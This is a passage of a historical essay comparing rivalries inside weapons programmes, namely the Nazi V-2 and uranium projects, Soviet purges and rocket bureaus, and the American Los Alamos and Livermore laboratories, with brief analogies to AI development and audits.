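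During 1944, Himmler's SS came to matter more to the rocket's managers than the air force did, because it could imprison them. The National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program*, an interview with Neufeld, describes how the Gestapo, the secret police, arrested von Braun and three colleagues that March. They had apparently said at a party, while drunk, that Germany would probably lose the war and that their real task was to build a spaceship. Dornberger and Speer got them released. After army officers tried to kill Hitler in July, Himmler put an SS general, Hans Kammler, in charge of the V-2. Neufeld's *The Rocket and the Reich* (2013), a history of the project first published in 1995, treats Himmler's eventual domination of the programme as a main subject.

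The SS also controlled the concentration camps, and the rocket's managers wanted workers. *Engineering Consent* (Petersen, 2005) shows that the managers sought prisoners on their own initiative. In April 1943 Arthur Rudolph, who planned production at Peenemünde, toured an aircraft factory that used camp labour. He recommended the same arrangement, partly because SS guards would keep the programme secret. Dornberger separately proposed using 2,200 skilled prisoners at a plant in Austria. The first 200 prisoners reached Peenemünde in June.

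In August British bombers struck Peenemünde, and Hitler ordered production moved underground. Prisoners extended the tunnels of an old mine near Nordhausen and slept inside them while the blasting went on. Neufeld (2020) recounts in *“Wonder Weapons” and Slave Labor* that 3,000 had died by the end of the first winter, and that the SS had sent another 3,000 who were ill or dying to other camps, where they were certain to die. He estimates that the V-2 programme at Nordhausen caused at least 10,000 of the 20,000 to 25,000 deaths in the surrounding camp system. The missile itself killed slightly more than 5,000 people on the Allied side.

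Most of these deaths cannot be blamed on the rivalry between the army and the air force. Fighting on the Eastern Front had left German factories short of skilled men, and bombing drove the work underground. The war explains the demand for labour, but not the decision to use prisoners or to treat their lives as worthless. Rivalry may still have contributed by adding to the haste. The missile was so urgent that nobody built proper barracks that first winter, and the army had campaigned since 1939 for that degree of urgency. But Hitler's wish for a weapon of revenge, after defeats abroad and air raids on German cities, would have created much of the pressure anyway.

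Neufeld also warns that other accounts exaggerate the quarrel between the services. Their engineers cooperated, and in September 1942 the air force's commander, Hermann Göring, approved a joint anti-aircraft missile. The V-1 never endangered the V-2's survival. Neufeld estimates that the struggle over priority delayed the V-2 by a few months at most, and that perhaps a few more were lost because too many projects had top priority. The long delays came from difficult engineering. The rivalry for resources best explains how the V-2's leaders promoted the programme. They promised deadlines they could not meet, began a factory too soon and hid a production figure from Hitler.

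### A divided stock of uranium

German physicists began studying nuclear reactors nearly two years before the United States made a serious effort, but they worked in three groups with no central leadership. Werner Heisenberg, the best known of them, led the Berlin group's reactor experiments, Kurt Diebner led a group at Gottow, and a third group worked at Leipzig. *Tracking the journey of a uranium cube* (Koeth and Hiebert, 2019) attributes the slow progress partly to fierce competition for limited resources, bitter personal rivalries and poor management.

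The materials in shortest supply were uranium metal and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. When a uranium atom splits, it releases two or three neutrons, some of which may split other atoms. Heavy water slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to do so. A reactor sustains itself, or becomes critical, when each generation of neutrons produces another at least as large. In a small pile of uranium, too many neutrons escape through the surface. A larger pile has less surface for its volume, so adding uranium can turn a failed reactor into a working one.

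As the Allies advanced, officials moved Heisenberg's experiment to a cave under a castle at Haigerloch, in south-west Germany. There, in early 1945, his team hung 664 uranium cubes, each about two inches on a side and about five pounds in weight, on cables in a tank of heavy water surrounded by graphite. The reactor did not become critical. Heisenberg later wrote that it had been only a little too small, and a modern computer simulation that Koeth and Hiebert cite suggests it might have worked with 50% more cubes.

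The simulation required about 996 cubes. Koeth found papers in the American National Archives about roughly 400 other cubes of the same size and shape, from an experiment that Diebner's group had abandoned. Together the two groups had about 1,064, some 70 more than required. Koeth and Hiebert conclude that Germany could have built a working reactor if its physicists had pooled their uranium.

Koeth and Hiebert's arithmetic shows that there was enough uranium for the larger reactor, but not that it would have run. A larger core would also have needed more heavy water or a different layout, and they do not show that the Germans had enough heavy water to fill it. Saboteurs and bombers reduced the supply in 1943 by attacking the Norwegian plant that produced it. In one passage, Koeth and Hiebert make the more modest claim that pooling would have brought the Germans "significantly closer" to a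 working reactor, which the evidence supports better. A working reactor would still not have been a bomb. German leaders gave nuclear research far fewer resources than the rocket because, as Neufeld notes, they did not think an atomic bomb was feasible before the war ended.

The physicists also had less to lose than Himmler's opponents. By the last winter of the war they expected Germany to be defeated, and they hoped to save the reputation of German physics by building the first self-sustaining reactor, not knowing that the Americans had done it in 1942. A group that came second would lose prestige and perhaps its materials. This risk kept the groups from combining their uranium, but it apparently did not make them work any faster. The work at Haigerloch was hurried, but the approaching Allied armies easily explain that.

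The rocket and uranium contests differed in what a faction could do to get ahead. Dornberger could gain steel and workers by promising Hitler an earlier date or a bigger effect, even before the engineers had solved their problems. Rivalry therefore brought decisions forward, although the weapon arrived late. Heisenberg could not have obtained another 332 uranium cubes by making promises while Diebner's group held its own stock. A reactor also needs a minimum amount of uranium, so if two groups each have half that amount, neither can build a reactor. Splitting computing power could have the same effect if a project needed most of its chips for one training run. Soviet rocket designers later divided their resources between rival bureaus too, with the added danger that one engineer might denounce another.

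## Soviet rocketry: denunciations, rival bureaus and the Moon programme

Sergei Korolev designed the rocket that launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, and Valentin Glushko designed its engines. They had known each other since the early 1930s, and during Stalin's purges the secret police made each of them denounce the other. In the early 1960s they quarrelled over the engines for a Moon rocket and stopped working together. The two periods make an unusual comparison because some of the people, and even some of the technical arguments, stayed the same, while the penalty for losing fell from death or a labour camp to the loss of a contract.

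### Quotas for arrest and execution

In July 1937 Stalin told regional party and police chiefs to register former kulaks (peasants whom the state had classed as rich) and criminals who had returned from camps or exile. The police were to shoot the most hostile. The chiefs had five days to propose numbers. Nikolai Yezhov, head of the secret police (the NKVD), adjusted these and put them into Order No. 00447, which the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, approved on 31 July. The order set quotas of 75,950 executions and 193,000 sentences of eight to ten years, according to *Stalin's Loyal Executioner* (Jansen and Petrov, 2002), a biography of Yezhov. The text in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Mass Repressions* gives slightly lower totals. Panels of three, usually the local police chief, party secretary and prosecutor, decided each case.

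Regions had to ask for higher quotas, and many did. Western Siberia started with a quota of 5,000 executions, and by early October its panel had passed almost 14,000 death sentences. Omsk started with 1,000 and had condemned 11,050 people to death by December, when its police chief was asking Yezhov to approve the last 50, who exceeded his latest quota. In February 1938, the party secretary in Gorky reported that the panel there had finished its work and sentenced 9,600 people, according to a telegram in the Bukovsky Archive's *Great Terror in Gorky Region* (2016). He asked for 3,000 more executions, 2,000 more camp sentences and a later deadline. That month the Ukrainian police requested another 30,000, according to a list in the Bukovsky Archive (2017).

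The operation was supposed to take four months but went on until November 1938. The panels sentenced 767,397 people, 386,798 of them to death, about five times the original quota for executions.

Two police chiefs left different accounts of the Moscow meeting at which Yezhov prepared them for the operation. One testified that the chiefs tried to outdo each other with enormous figures. The other, Sergei Mironov of Western Siberia, said that Yezhov threatened the slow ones with arrest and that everyone left depressed. Both men were under arrest when they testified, so neither account is very reliable, but the two are compatible. A chief risked becoming a victim himself if he asked for too few victims, and was unlikely to get into trouble for asking for too many. Yezhov told the new chief in Smolensk that it was better to go too far than not far enough. One of Mironov's men said the mood "reached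 ecstasy" when they heard that their province ranked second in the country for eliminating enemies.

This resembles the contest between the Nazi governors in Poland, but it probably affected the overall result less. Jansen and Petrov think competition between regions did not change the direction of the terror, because Moscow encouraged the requests, Stalin or the Politburo approved the increases, and most regions kept within them. *Regional influences on the formulation and implementation of NKVD Order 00447* (2010) calls the regions' part "significant, but subordinate". The terror also had an outside cause, as Stalin expected a war and wanted to destroy anyone who might help an invader. But fear of invasion poorly explains some details, such as Yezhov's order to shoot prisoners over seventy.

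The operation also removed the few remaining legal checks. The chief prosecutor, Andrei Vyshinsky, told regional prosecutors that arrests no longer needed their prior approval. In a parallel case against local officials, Mironov objected that some of the evidence was unconvincing, and Yezhov told him to act more boldly.

### Arrests at the rocket institute

The best-known rocket cases belonged to a purge of officials and specialists that was separate from the cases handled by panels working to quotas. The Reactive Scientific Research Institute, known as RNII, opened in Moscow in September 1933 when the government merged two rocket groups. Ivan Kleymyonov, from the older Leningrad group, became director, and Korolev, from the Moscow group, became his deputy. They disagreed about the institute's direction, and in 1934 Georgy Langemak, another Leningrad man, replaced Korolev.

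The engineers also argued about propellants. Glushko wanted to burn fuel with nitric acid, which was cheap and easy to obtain and did not need a complicated ignition system. Others wanted liquid oxygen. Siddiqi (2014) writes in *Fighting Each Other*, a study of the Soviet Moon rocket, that the dispute almost tore the institute apart and that many engineers left in disgust, which they could still do at that stage.

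In November 1937 the police arrested Kleymyonov and Langemak. They extracted a false confession from Langemak and used it against Kleymyonov. Both men were shot the following January. The police arrested Glushko in March 1938 and Korolev in June, on invented charges of sabotaging equipment. Korolev spent months at a gold mine in Kolyma, in the far north-east, where many prisoners died. The police later put him and Glushko to work in a prison design bureau, with Korolev as Glushko's deputy, and released them in 1944.

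As the others fell, Andrei Kostikov, an engineer at the institute, replaced Langemak as chief engineer and later ran the institute. In 1941 he received one of the country's highest honours for the Katyusha rocket launcher, much of which was the work of Langemak and others. In 1944 he too went to prison for a time, after failing to deliver a rocket-powered fighter.

How far Kostikov caused the arrests is disputed. His accusers say he complained to the party about the institute's leaders in 1937 and point out that he later signed a technical report that the police used against Korolev and Glushko. His defenders reply that the police did not need his help. The institute's patron had been Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, whom Stalin had executed in June 1937, and that connection alone could have condemned Kleymyonov. The matter is hard to settle from the case files, which are full of statements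 that interrogators wrote or forced out of prisoners. Korolev and Glushko denounced each other too, and nobody takes this as evidence that either wanted the other's job.

Even if Kostikov caused none of the arrests, his colleagues could see that he had gained from them. For an engineer at RNII in 1938, a rival's success might mean prison or death, which puts enmity close to 1. Because an ordinary equipment failure could be treated as sabotage, engineers also had a strong reason to hide failures, although the arrests don't prove that anyone at the institute did so. The arrests more clearly weakened the country's defences. Three years before the German invasion, the Soviet Union had shot or imprisoned most of its best rocket designers, a loss that foreign rivalry can't explain.

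### Four design bureaus

After the war the Soviet Union developed its missiles in design bureaus, state organisations each led by a chief designer. Korolev's bureau, near Moscow, built the first intercontinental missile, the R-7, and then Sputnik. Glushko ran a separate bureau that made most of the large engines. By the early 1960s Korolev faced competition from Mikhail Yangel, who built missiles in the Ukrainian city of Dnepropetrovsk, and Vladimir Chelomei, who had begun with cruise missiles for the navy.

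All four depended on the state for money, but they competed for it in a kind of market. The Military-Industrial Commission received proposals, and in principle the armed forces chose the one that best met their needs. In practice, Siddiqi explains, personal connections mattered a great deal. Korolev could telephone Nikita Khrushchev, who led the country until 1964. Yangel came from the city where Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's successor, had been a regional party secretary, and Chelomei employed Khrushchev's son.

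Designers exaggerated what their rockets could do and promised early completion dates. The commission's officials were mostly veterans of the missile industry who knew little about space, so they had no good way to compare Chelomei's winged spacecraft for Mars with a modest photographic satellite from Korolev. If both designers had powerful friends, the safest course was to approve both projects. In the late 1960s Chelomei and Yangel fought so hard over the next generation of missiles that people called it the little civil war. Brezhnev could not decide between them and spent billions of roubles funding both.

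A chief designer who lost such a contest might lose money, staff and occasionally his whole bureau, but he no longer expected to be shot. He could usually find another customer, because the armed forces wanted so many missiles. Enmity was therefore much lower than in 1938. The bureaus' behaviour suggests that lower stakes let people survive the rivalry but did not stop it from harming their work.

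A single authority did not always lead to rival bureaus. Siddiqi describes the Soviet atomic bomb project as an exception, with almost limitless resources and no competition until the late 1950s. People have less to fight over when their project has ample resources. The security services were also closely involved, and the leading scientists had some protection from political campaigns.

### The R-16 explosion

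The R-7 burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which boils at −183°C, so crews had to load it shortly before launch. Early versions took up to 20 hours to prepare, which made them almost useless as weapons. Yangel's R-16, with engines designed by Glushko, used propellants that remain liquid at roughly room temperature, so crews could keep it ready to fire. Korolev's competing missile, the R-9, still used liquid oxygen, but he promised the armed forces that crews could launch it quickly.

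In October 1960 Yangel's team was at the launch site in Kazakhstan, trying to launch the R-16 for the first time before 7 November, the anniversary of the Revolution. Technicians filled the tanks on 23 October and then found faults in the electrical system and the fuel lines. Draining the missile was the safe course but would have meant a long delay, so the commission in charge decided to repair it with the propellants on board. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who headed both the commission and the country's missile forces, sat on a chair near the rocket while people worked on it.

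On the evening of 24 October, as technicians prepared the missile for launch, a stray command fired the second-stage engine. Its flame burned through the full tanks of the first stage below. Nedelin died, along with many engineers and soldiers. Yangel survived because he had gone to a shelter to smoke. Siddiqi puts the number of dead at nearly 90, many of them poisoned by the propellants. Other counts range from fewer than 80 to more than 120.

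Soviet newspapers reported that Nedelin had been killed in an air crash, and the Soviet public did not read the true story until 1989. The government was hiding the failure from foreigners and its citizens, which is different from the secrecy that marks an internal race. Yangel did not hide the disaster from his superiors. Khrushchev heard about it straight away, and Brezhnev went to the site to lead an inquiry.

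Competition with the R-9 gave Yangel a reason to fly early, but it may not have made much difference. The armed forces already preferred his kind of propellant. The Soviet Union also had only a handful of intercontinental missiles while the United States was deploying its own, so the generals would have been impatient even if Yangel had had no competitor. The accident does show a weakness in the case for an arbiter, which is that a superior can hold everyone to the same precautions only if he isn't committed to the same deadline. Nedelin had the authority to order the tanks drained, but he was in as much of a hurry as anyone.

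### The quarrel over the N1's engines

In June 1960 the government approved Korolev's plan for the N1, a much larger rocket meant to lift 60 to 80 tons into orbit. Khrushchev wanted an answer to American plans in space. To win approval, Korolev's team wrote that the rocket could launch "space battle stations", an idea that did not come from the armed forces. In September a senior procurement officer, General Aleksandr Mrykin, asked what military use such heavy spacecraft could have. Korolev later conceded in a letter that some of his proposals might seem "somewhat fantastic".

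By the time the N1 needed engines, Korolev and Glushko were barely cooperating. Late in 1959 Korolev had written to Brezhnev, who oversaw the missile programme for the party, asking him to remove Glushko from the R-9. Korolev complained that Glushko delivered late, and wanted to give the work to Nikolai Kuznetsov, an aircraft engine designer who had never built a rocket engine. Glushko protested, and the ministry kept him on and forbade Korolev to test anyone else's engine for that missile.

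The N1 revived the old argument about propellants. Korolev wanted kerosene and liquid oxygen, which have a higher specific impulse than storable propellants. This means that the same amount of propellant produces a greater change in momentum, so a rocket of the same weight can carry more into orbit. Glushko proposed a storable combination, nitrogen tetroxide and a fuel called UDMH. These ignite on contact, which makes an engine easier to start, but they are highly toxic.

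Glushko had good reasons for his choice. In the early 1950s he had tried to build a large single-chamber engine that burned liquid oxygen, but violent oscillations in the burning gas made one engine after another explode on the test stand. He was also building storable-propellant engines for several military missiles and could have used much of the same work on the N1. Korolev's engineers replied that a newer type of engine, which wasted less gas in driving its pumps, would avoid the oscillations. American engineers considered that type beyond the technology of the day, so Korolev's proposal was the riskier one.

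In July 1962 Khrushchev had a commission settle the matter. Its chairman was Mstislav Keldysh, a mathematician and president of the Academy of Sciences, and it spent two weeks on the plans. Glushko priced UDMH at 1,800 roubles a ton and kerosene at 39, while Korolev put them at 2,143 and 80. They agreed that Glushko's fuel was far more expensive but disputed the cost of keeping oxygen cold. Glushko thought this would cancel the saving from kerosene. Korolev answered that the R-9 programme had already developed the equipment.

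Both men also appealed to American practice. Glushko said the Americans were urgently changing to nitrogen tetroxide, while Korolev said that 95% of American work on rocket engines concerned liquid oxygen. Both claims had some truth, since the United States was adopting storable propellants for missiles and keeping liquid oxygen for its Saturn space rockets. The commission therefore could not use the American example to choose a propellant until it had decided what the N1 was for.

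The commission voted unanimously for Korolev. Glushko rejected the decision and refused to build oxygen engines for the N1. Khrushchev invited both men and their wives to his country house but failed to reconcile them. The engine contract went to Kuznetsov, whose bureau had never flown a rocket engine.

Unlike Hitler, Khrushchev had the question examined, got a clear answer and tried in person to reconcile Glushko, the loser, to it. But he needed Glushko's engines for his missiles, and Glushko knew it. Stalin's police could make Glushko design engines in prison, but Khrushchev had given up that method and had no other that worked on a man the armed forces could not do without.

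### Two Moon programmes

Glushko went on attacking the project from outside. Before the commission met, he had secretly offered Yangel the engines he was developing for the N1, for use in a competing rocket. In 1964 he raised the propellant question again, and Keldysh told him the argument was a waste of time. He then joined Chelomei in proposing another giant rocket, which they said could still beat the Americans to the Moon. The government funded it while more than 500 organisations were working on the N1, and did not drop it until 1968.

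By then the Moon programme had been split for years. In August 1964, three years after President Kennedy set the same goal for the United States, the government formally committed to a landing. It gave the landing to Korolev and a simpler flight around the Moon to Chelomei. Chelomei lost his patron when Khrushchev fell from power that October. The following year Korolev's bureau took over the spacecraft for the flight around the Moon, but it still had to use Chelomei's rocket, the Proton. Johnson (1995), in *The Soviet Reach for the Moon*, notes that the two Soviet missions used very different hardware, so a flight around the Moon did much less to prepare for a landing than it did in the American programme. He considers the failure to perfect the Proton and the N1 a core cause of the Soviet defeat.

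Korolev died in January 1966, and his deputy, Vasily Mishin, inherited the N1. To land a man on the Moon with a single launch, the designers had raised the rocket's payload from 75 tons to 95. Popular Science's *This Rocket Failed to Put Soviets on the Moon* explains that they did this partly by chilling the propellants to fit more into the tanks and partly by adding six engines to the first stage. That stage now had thirty engines, while the first stage of the American Saturn V had five much larger ones.

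The break with Glushko had more effect on who made the thirty engines than on how many there were, since his own proposal assumed that 24 would be firing at once.

The decision not to build a test stand for the complete first stage did more damage. Engineers fired engines separately but never ran all thirty together on the ground, so they could not study there how the engines, pipes and controls affected one another. Early versions of the engine could be fired only once, which meant that the engines installed on the rocket had never been fired. The factory tested samples from each batch and accepted the rest if the samples passed.

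### Four failed launches

All four N1s that flew were lost before the first stage finished firing. On 21 February 1969 a fire broke out near the engines of the first rocket, and the control system shut down every engine about a minute into the flight. The wreckage fell about 48 kilometres from the pad, according to daviddarling.info's *N-1*.

The second N1 flew on 3 July, less than two weeks before Apollo 11 launched. RussianSpaceWeb reports that it had only some of the improvements engineers had recommended after the first failure. At lift-off an oxygen pump exploded in one of the engines, and the fully fuelled rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad. Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn't Beat Us To The Moon* attributes the explosion to a loose bolt that a technician had overlooked, while other accounts mention only debris.

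The Americans landed on 20 July. The third N1 flew in June 1971, began to roll uncontrollably and broke up within a minute. The fourth, in November 1972, came closest to success, but an explosion destroyed it a few seconds before the first stage was due to separate.

The government suspended the programme in 1974, dismissed Mishin and put Glushko in charge of Korolev's old bureau. Glushko soon proposed a new family of giant rockets that burned kerosene and liquid oxygen, the combination he had refused to use for the N1. This makes his earlier objections look less like a fixed technical principle, though they may have been sincere, since engine technology had advanced in the meantime.

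Kuznetsov's engines proved better than their early record suggested. His team kept working on them, and managers stored 150 for almost twenty years. An American company bought about three dozen in the 1990s, and modified versions powered the first flights of the Antares rocket from 2013. They still had weaknesses, and one Antares exploded in October 2014 after an oxygen pump failed in one of these engines. The engines' later use suggests that Kuznetsov's inexperience hurt the N1 mainly by causing delays that the programme could not absorb.

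### The American race and the shortage of money

Much of the haste clearly came from competition with the United States. In *Rockets and People*, the memoirs of Korolev's deputy Chertok, the volume on the lunar project is titled *The Moon Race*. American plans helped to get the N1 approved in 1960, and the approach of Apollo 11 is enough to explain why Mishin's team launched a partly corrected rocket in July 1969. But Soviet leaders got much of their picture of America from designers who wanted money, much as Hitler had relied on Dornberger, who also wanted money. The leaders found it hard to tell real American programmes from journalists' speculation, so each designer could pick the evidence that suited him.

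Lack of money also explains much of the programme's failure. The armed forces controlled most of the budget and had little use for a Moon rocket. Marshal Rodion Malinovskii, the defence minister, said in 1965 that the country could not afford one. His successor refused an official's request for help, saying he would provide neither people nor money. A stand for test-firing the whole first stage would have been slow and expensive to build, so the designers would probably have been tempted to do without one even if they had all been friends. The United States also saved time by flying the complete Saturn V on its first launch instead of testing one stage at a time in flight, but NASA could afford to test the stages thoroughly on the ground first.

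Rivalry made the shortage worse. Glushko's engines occupied most of the best test facilities, and Kuznetsov got few resources to build his own. Military need explains part of this, because Glushko's engines were for missiles, but not why the state paid for Chelomei's competing Moon rocket while the N1 was short of money.

Glushko's refusal is the decision hardest to explain by the race with the Americans. A state that cared only about winning that race would have put its most experienced engine designer to work on its most important rocket, with whichever propellant the commission preferred. Korolev's earlier attempt to have Glushko removed from the R-9 and Glushko's secret offer to Yangel are also hard to explain that way. Glushko and Korolev both had technical arguments, but by 1962 each was also protecting an organisation that depended on winning the next contract.

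Siddiqi's view that these choices doomed the N1 may be too strong. The third rocket was lost because it rolled, a control problem that better engines might not have solved. Glushko's engines would also have needed testing together. With his help the programme would have had more experience and better access to test stands, but it would still have started late and been short of money.

In 1966 the Military-Industrial Commission tried to limit the chief designers' influence by securing a decree that every proposal for a new weapon must begin with a detailed technical plan, which officials would circulate before the designer spoke to the country's leaders. According to an official history, the rule prevented much wasteful spending. But it did not stop the little civil war, because the two designers had patrons at the top and Brezhnev was unwilling to disappoint either of them.

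## American weapons laboratories: rivalry with outside checks

The United States also divided its weapons work between rivals. From 1952, the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico and the Livermore laboratory in California both designed nuclear warheads. The University of California managed both for the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that answered to the president and to a joint committee of Congress. The laboratories were not strictly part of a controlling group, because outsiders could question their work and refuse them money. Scientists who lost a contest kept their jobs and were not arrested. Even so, Livermore promised a warhead it did not yet know how to build, and many of the warheads it delivered would not have exploded.

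### A second laboratory

Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos, thought the laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, was neglecting the project. According to Washington Monthly, Teller and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, successfully lobbied Congress for a second weapons laboratory. The new laboratory, Livermore, opened in September 1952. Los Alamos set off the first large hydrogen explosion two months later, so Teller's complaint was at least exaggerated.

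The new laboratory, Livermore, had to justify its existence. In *Warhead politics*, Francis (1995) traces the two laboratories' strategies to military demand, support in Congress for competition, Livermore's position as the "second lab", and an informal rule against duplicating each other's work. Livermore could hardly prosper by copying Los Alamos, so it had good reason to offer things that Los Alamos considered premature. In a press article, *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (2011), Francis says the laboratories' rivalry drove innovation as much as rivalry with the Soviet Union did, and made Livermore take more risks.

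For a new warhead, the Defense Department and the commission first studied what was feasible, with the laboratories' help, and then gave the job to one laboratory. The losing laboratory missed some prestige and interesting work but could expect another chance soon. A third laboratory, Sandia, engineered the warheads' electrical and other non-nuclear parts. According to Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, its funding and staff stayed roughly level for decades after 1958, and most of its engineers assumed that another bomb would always follow the current one. They joked that they could never bury their mistakes deeply enough, since they expected to still be on the staff when somebody found a flaw in their earlier work.

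There was therefore little enmity between Los Alamos and Livermore. Each laboratory wanted to win, but a Los Alamos physicist would presumably have preferred a sound Livermore warhead to a nuclear accident.

### Teller's promise to the Navy

In 1956 the Navy was planning to put a version of the Army's Jupiter missile on submarines. According to the Naval Submarine League, it would have stood more than 41 feet tall and weighed more than 80 tons. A submarine could have carried only four and would have had to surface to fire them.

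That summer the Navy sponsored Project Nobska, a study of anti-submarine warfare at Woods Hole. On 18 July Teller told the participants that a much lighter one-megaton warhead would be feasible within five years. He asked why anyone would put a 1958 warhead in a 1965 weapon. Carson Mark of Los Alamos was more cautious. *UGM-27 Polaris*, an online encyclopedia article, reports that Teller said decades later he had been glad of Mark's bashfulness. The Navy didn't much mind whether the warhead yielded half a megaton or a whole one, provided that it fitted the missile and arrived on time. In September the commission backed Teller's estimate, and in December the Navy left the Jupiter programme and began its own missile, Polaris.

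*The Polaris program*, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's official account, acknowledges that Teller had committed the laboratory to a warhead well beyond its proven ability. Harold Brown, who was responsible for part of the design, was not optimistic, but he and his colleagues set to work. Los Alamos sent only token representatives to the feasibility study, and Livermore received the assignment in August 1957.

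Dornberger had won support for the V-2 in much the same way, by promising more than his engineers could yet deliver. Teller's promise turned out better. The first Polaris submarine, the *George Washington*, went to sea on 15 November 1960 with sixteen armed missiles. The original plan had called for the first missiles in 1963 and full capability in 1965, but after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the government asked for the warhead several years sooner. Rivalry with the Soviet Union therefore explains most of the rush to deploy Polaris, but it explains less well why Livermore and Los Alamos, which both faced that rivalry, gave the Navy different estimates in 1956.

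### The warhead that corroded

The Polaris warhead, the W47, had two stages. The primary was a small fission bomb in which ordinary high explosive squeezed the fissile material until it could sustain a chain reaction, and its energy set off the secondary. A fire or crash might detonate the high explosive at a single point. A warhead is one-point safe if such an accident produces almost no nuclear yield, and one American guideline set the limit at the equivalent of four pounds of high explosive.

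Older bombs usually met this requirement by keeping the fissile material partly or wholly apart from the explosive. In the mid-1950s designers began adding small amounts of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, to increase the fission yield. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) explains that this made primaries smaller and lighter but left little room for mechanical safeguards. Computers could not reliably predict what an accident would do, so designers had to detonate a primary at one point and measure the result.

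Tri-Valley CAREs (2025), a group that monitors Livermore, lists two such tests of the W47's primary in mid-October 1958. One produced the equivalent of 115 tons of high explosive, more than 50,000 times the four-pound limit, and the other about 24 tons. On 31 October the United States began a voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests, so Livermore could not test a safer design.

Livermore instead fitted a mechanical device to keep the primary from producing a nuclear explosion until the warhead went through its arming sequence. According to *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987), the designers had full confidence in the device because similar ones had worked in other weapons. But corrosion kept the mechanism from completing its movement in many of the warheads that inspectors sampled. Miller and his co-authors, all from Livermore, write that "a large fraction"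 of the W47s would have been duds and that the number was growing as the warheads aged, but they don't give a percentage. Repairing the device would not solve the problem. Livermore had to replace the primary with one known to be one-point safe, and needed a nuclear test to certify the new design.

A complete test of the weapon had given no warning of the duds. On 6 May 1962 the submarine *Ethan Allen* fired a Polaris missile from the stockpile towards Christmas Island, and the warhead exploded as planned. But even if half the warheads had been duds, a single test would have had an even chance of success, and a test of a fairly new warhead is weak evidence about one that has been corroding for years. Livermore's account of Polaris describes this launch as a full demonstration of the programme's achievements and leaves out the duds.

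The rivalry between the laboratories explains Teller's promise better than it explains the duds. A light warhead left less room for safeguards, but Sputnik prompted the new schedule and President Eisenhower set the date of the moratorium. Los Alamos also had trouble with one-point safety, although it had been more cautious at Nobska.

### Los Alamos reports a danger

During the moratorium, designers at Los Alamos had time to study puzzling results from their last safety tests. In June 1959 Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer wrote a memorandum warning that a warhead's safety seemed to depend critically on where the explosive went off. A design could pass a test when the explosive was set off at one point and fail when it was set off at another. Their warning cast doubt on four weapon systems that had entered service the year before. The armed forces severely restricted the handling of the weapons,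 and the government halted some production.

Los Alamos could not redesign the warheads without nuclear tests, so in August it proposed a series of much smaller experiments. Each would use real high explosive but very little fissile material. The first would contain too little for any nuclear reaction, and the scientists would then add more in small steps until they detected the beginnings of a chain reaction. From this they would work out how the complete weapon would behave. Bradbury insisted that the president understand the full implications. Eisenhower approved the plan, limited the nuclear yield to the equivalent of one pound of high explosive, and agreed that such experiments were not weapons tests under the moratorium.

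The experiments began on 12 January 1960. By April they had answered the most urgent questions, and none had released nuclear energy equivalent to more than about a thousandth of a pound of explosive. Los Alamos had luckily tested a safer version of one warhead at full yield before the moratorium, so the government could fit it to weapons already in service. One of these refitted weapons fell from a B-52 that crashed at Palomares, Spain, in 1966. Its high explosive detonated and scattered plutonium, but without a nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt, who worked at Los Alamos, estimate that a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times as likely without the change.

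Osborne and Sayer's memorandum led to a meeting between Los Alamos and officials in Washington, and to money for more experiments, whereas a similar memorandum at the Soviet rocket institute in 1938 could have been used as evidence of sabotage. Hardly anyone outside Los Alamos heard of these experiments until Eisenhower's science adviser published a memoir in 1976, but the laboratory had not hidden the danger from the people it answered to.

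Thorn and Westervelt conclude that a country can get into serious trouble when it stops testing. Their own account supports a more mixed conclusion, because the moratorium gave Los Alamos time to notice the fault but ruled out the tests it would normally have used to correct it.

### Who found the faults

Rivalry should help most when designers look for mistakes in each other's work. The laboratories did review each other's designs, but the record of what they caught is thin. Miller and colleagues describe many faults that people found after the designs were supposedly finished, including these:

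| Warhead | Laboratory | Fault | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| W47 | Livermore | Corrosion jammed the safety device | Inspection of stored warheads |
| W68 | Livermore | High explosive decomposed and damaged the detonators | Routine inspection |
| W45 | Livermore | Half the expected yield after ageing | Nuclear test |
| B43 | Los Alamos | Half the expected yield after ageing | Nuclear test |
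| W52 | Los Alamos | A fraction of the expected yield after a change of explosive | Nuclear test |
| W80 | Los Alamos | Primary nearly failed at low temperature | Nuclear test |

They don't credit the rival laboratory with finding any of these faults. This may understate the value of mutual review, because a mistake that a rival caught early would not have reached the stockpile. But having two teams gives less protection than it seems to if both have learned the same physics, since both can then make the same mistake. The ageing problem affected six Los Alamos weapon families as well as Livermore's W45, and both laboratories had misunderstood how radioactive decay would affect the weapons.

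Los Alamos was cautious at Nobska but less so with the W52, a warhead for an Army missile. Accidents with the warhead's explosive killed six people in 1959, and Los Alamos replaced it with a safer one during the testing moratorium. The designers were so confident in their calculations that they did not test the new version right away when testing resumed in 1961. The warhead entered service in April 1962, and when they finally tested it, the yield was too low for military use. The N1 team also flew its rocket without first running the complete first stage on the ground, but Los Alamos had the money and facilities to correct its mistake within three months.

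Livermore's appetite for risk also did not produce noticeably more faults overall. Miller and colleagues found that 6 of its 16 designs (38%) that entered the stockpile after 1958 later needed nuclear tests to identify or resolve a problem, compared with 9 of 25 (36%) for Los Alamos. These numbers are small and don't measure how serious each problem was.

Regular inspection caught problems that appeared only with time. An audit at delivery, like those some people propose for AI, would have missed them. Besides the jammed safety devices, maintenance crews found corrosion on the W47's fissile material, and the government withdrew the worst warheads. Nuclear tests of the stockpile were less useful for finding such problems. The National Academies noted in 2002 that the yearly tests in the last decade of American testing had nearly all used newly made weapons, so they mainly checked production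 and revealed little about ageing.

From the late 1950s, formal groups outside the design teams studied the safety of whole weapon systems. Stevens records that their procedures provided for minority opinions, so a dissenter could reach senior officials without first persuading colleagues.

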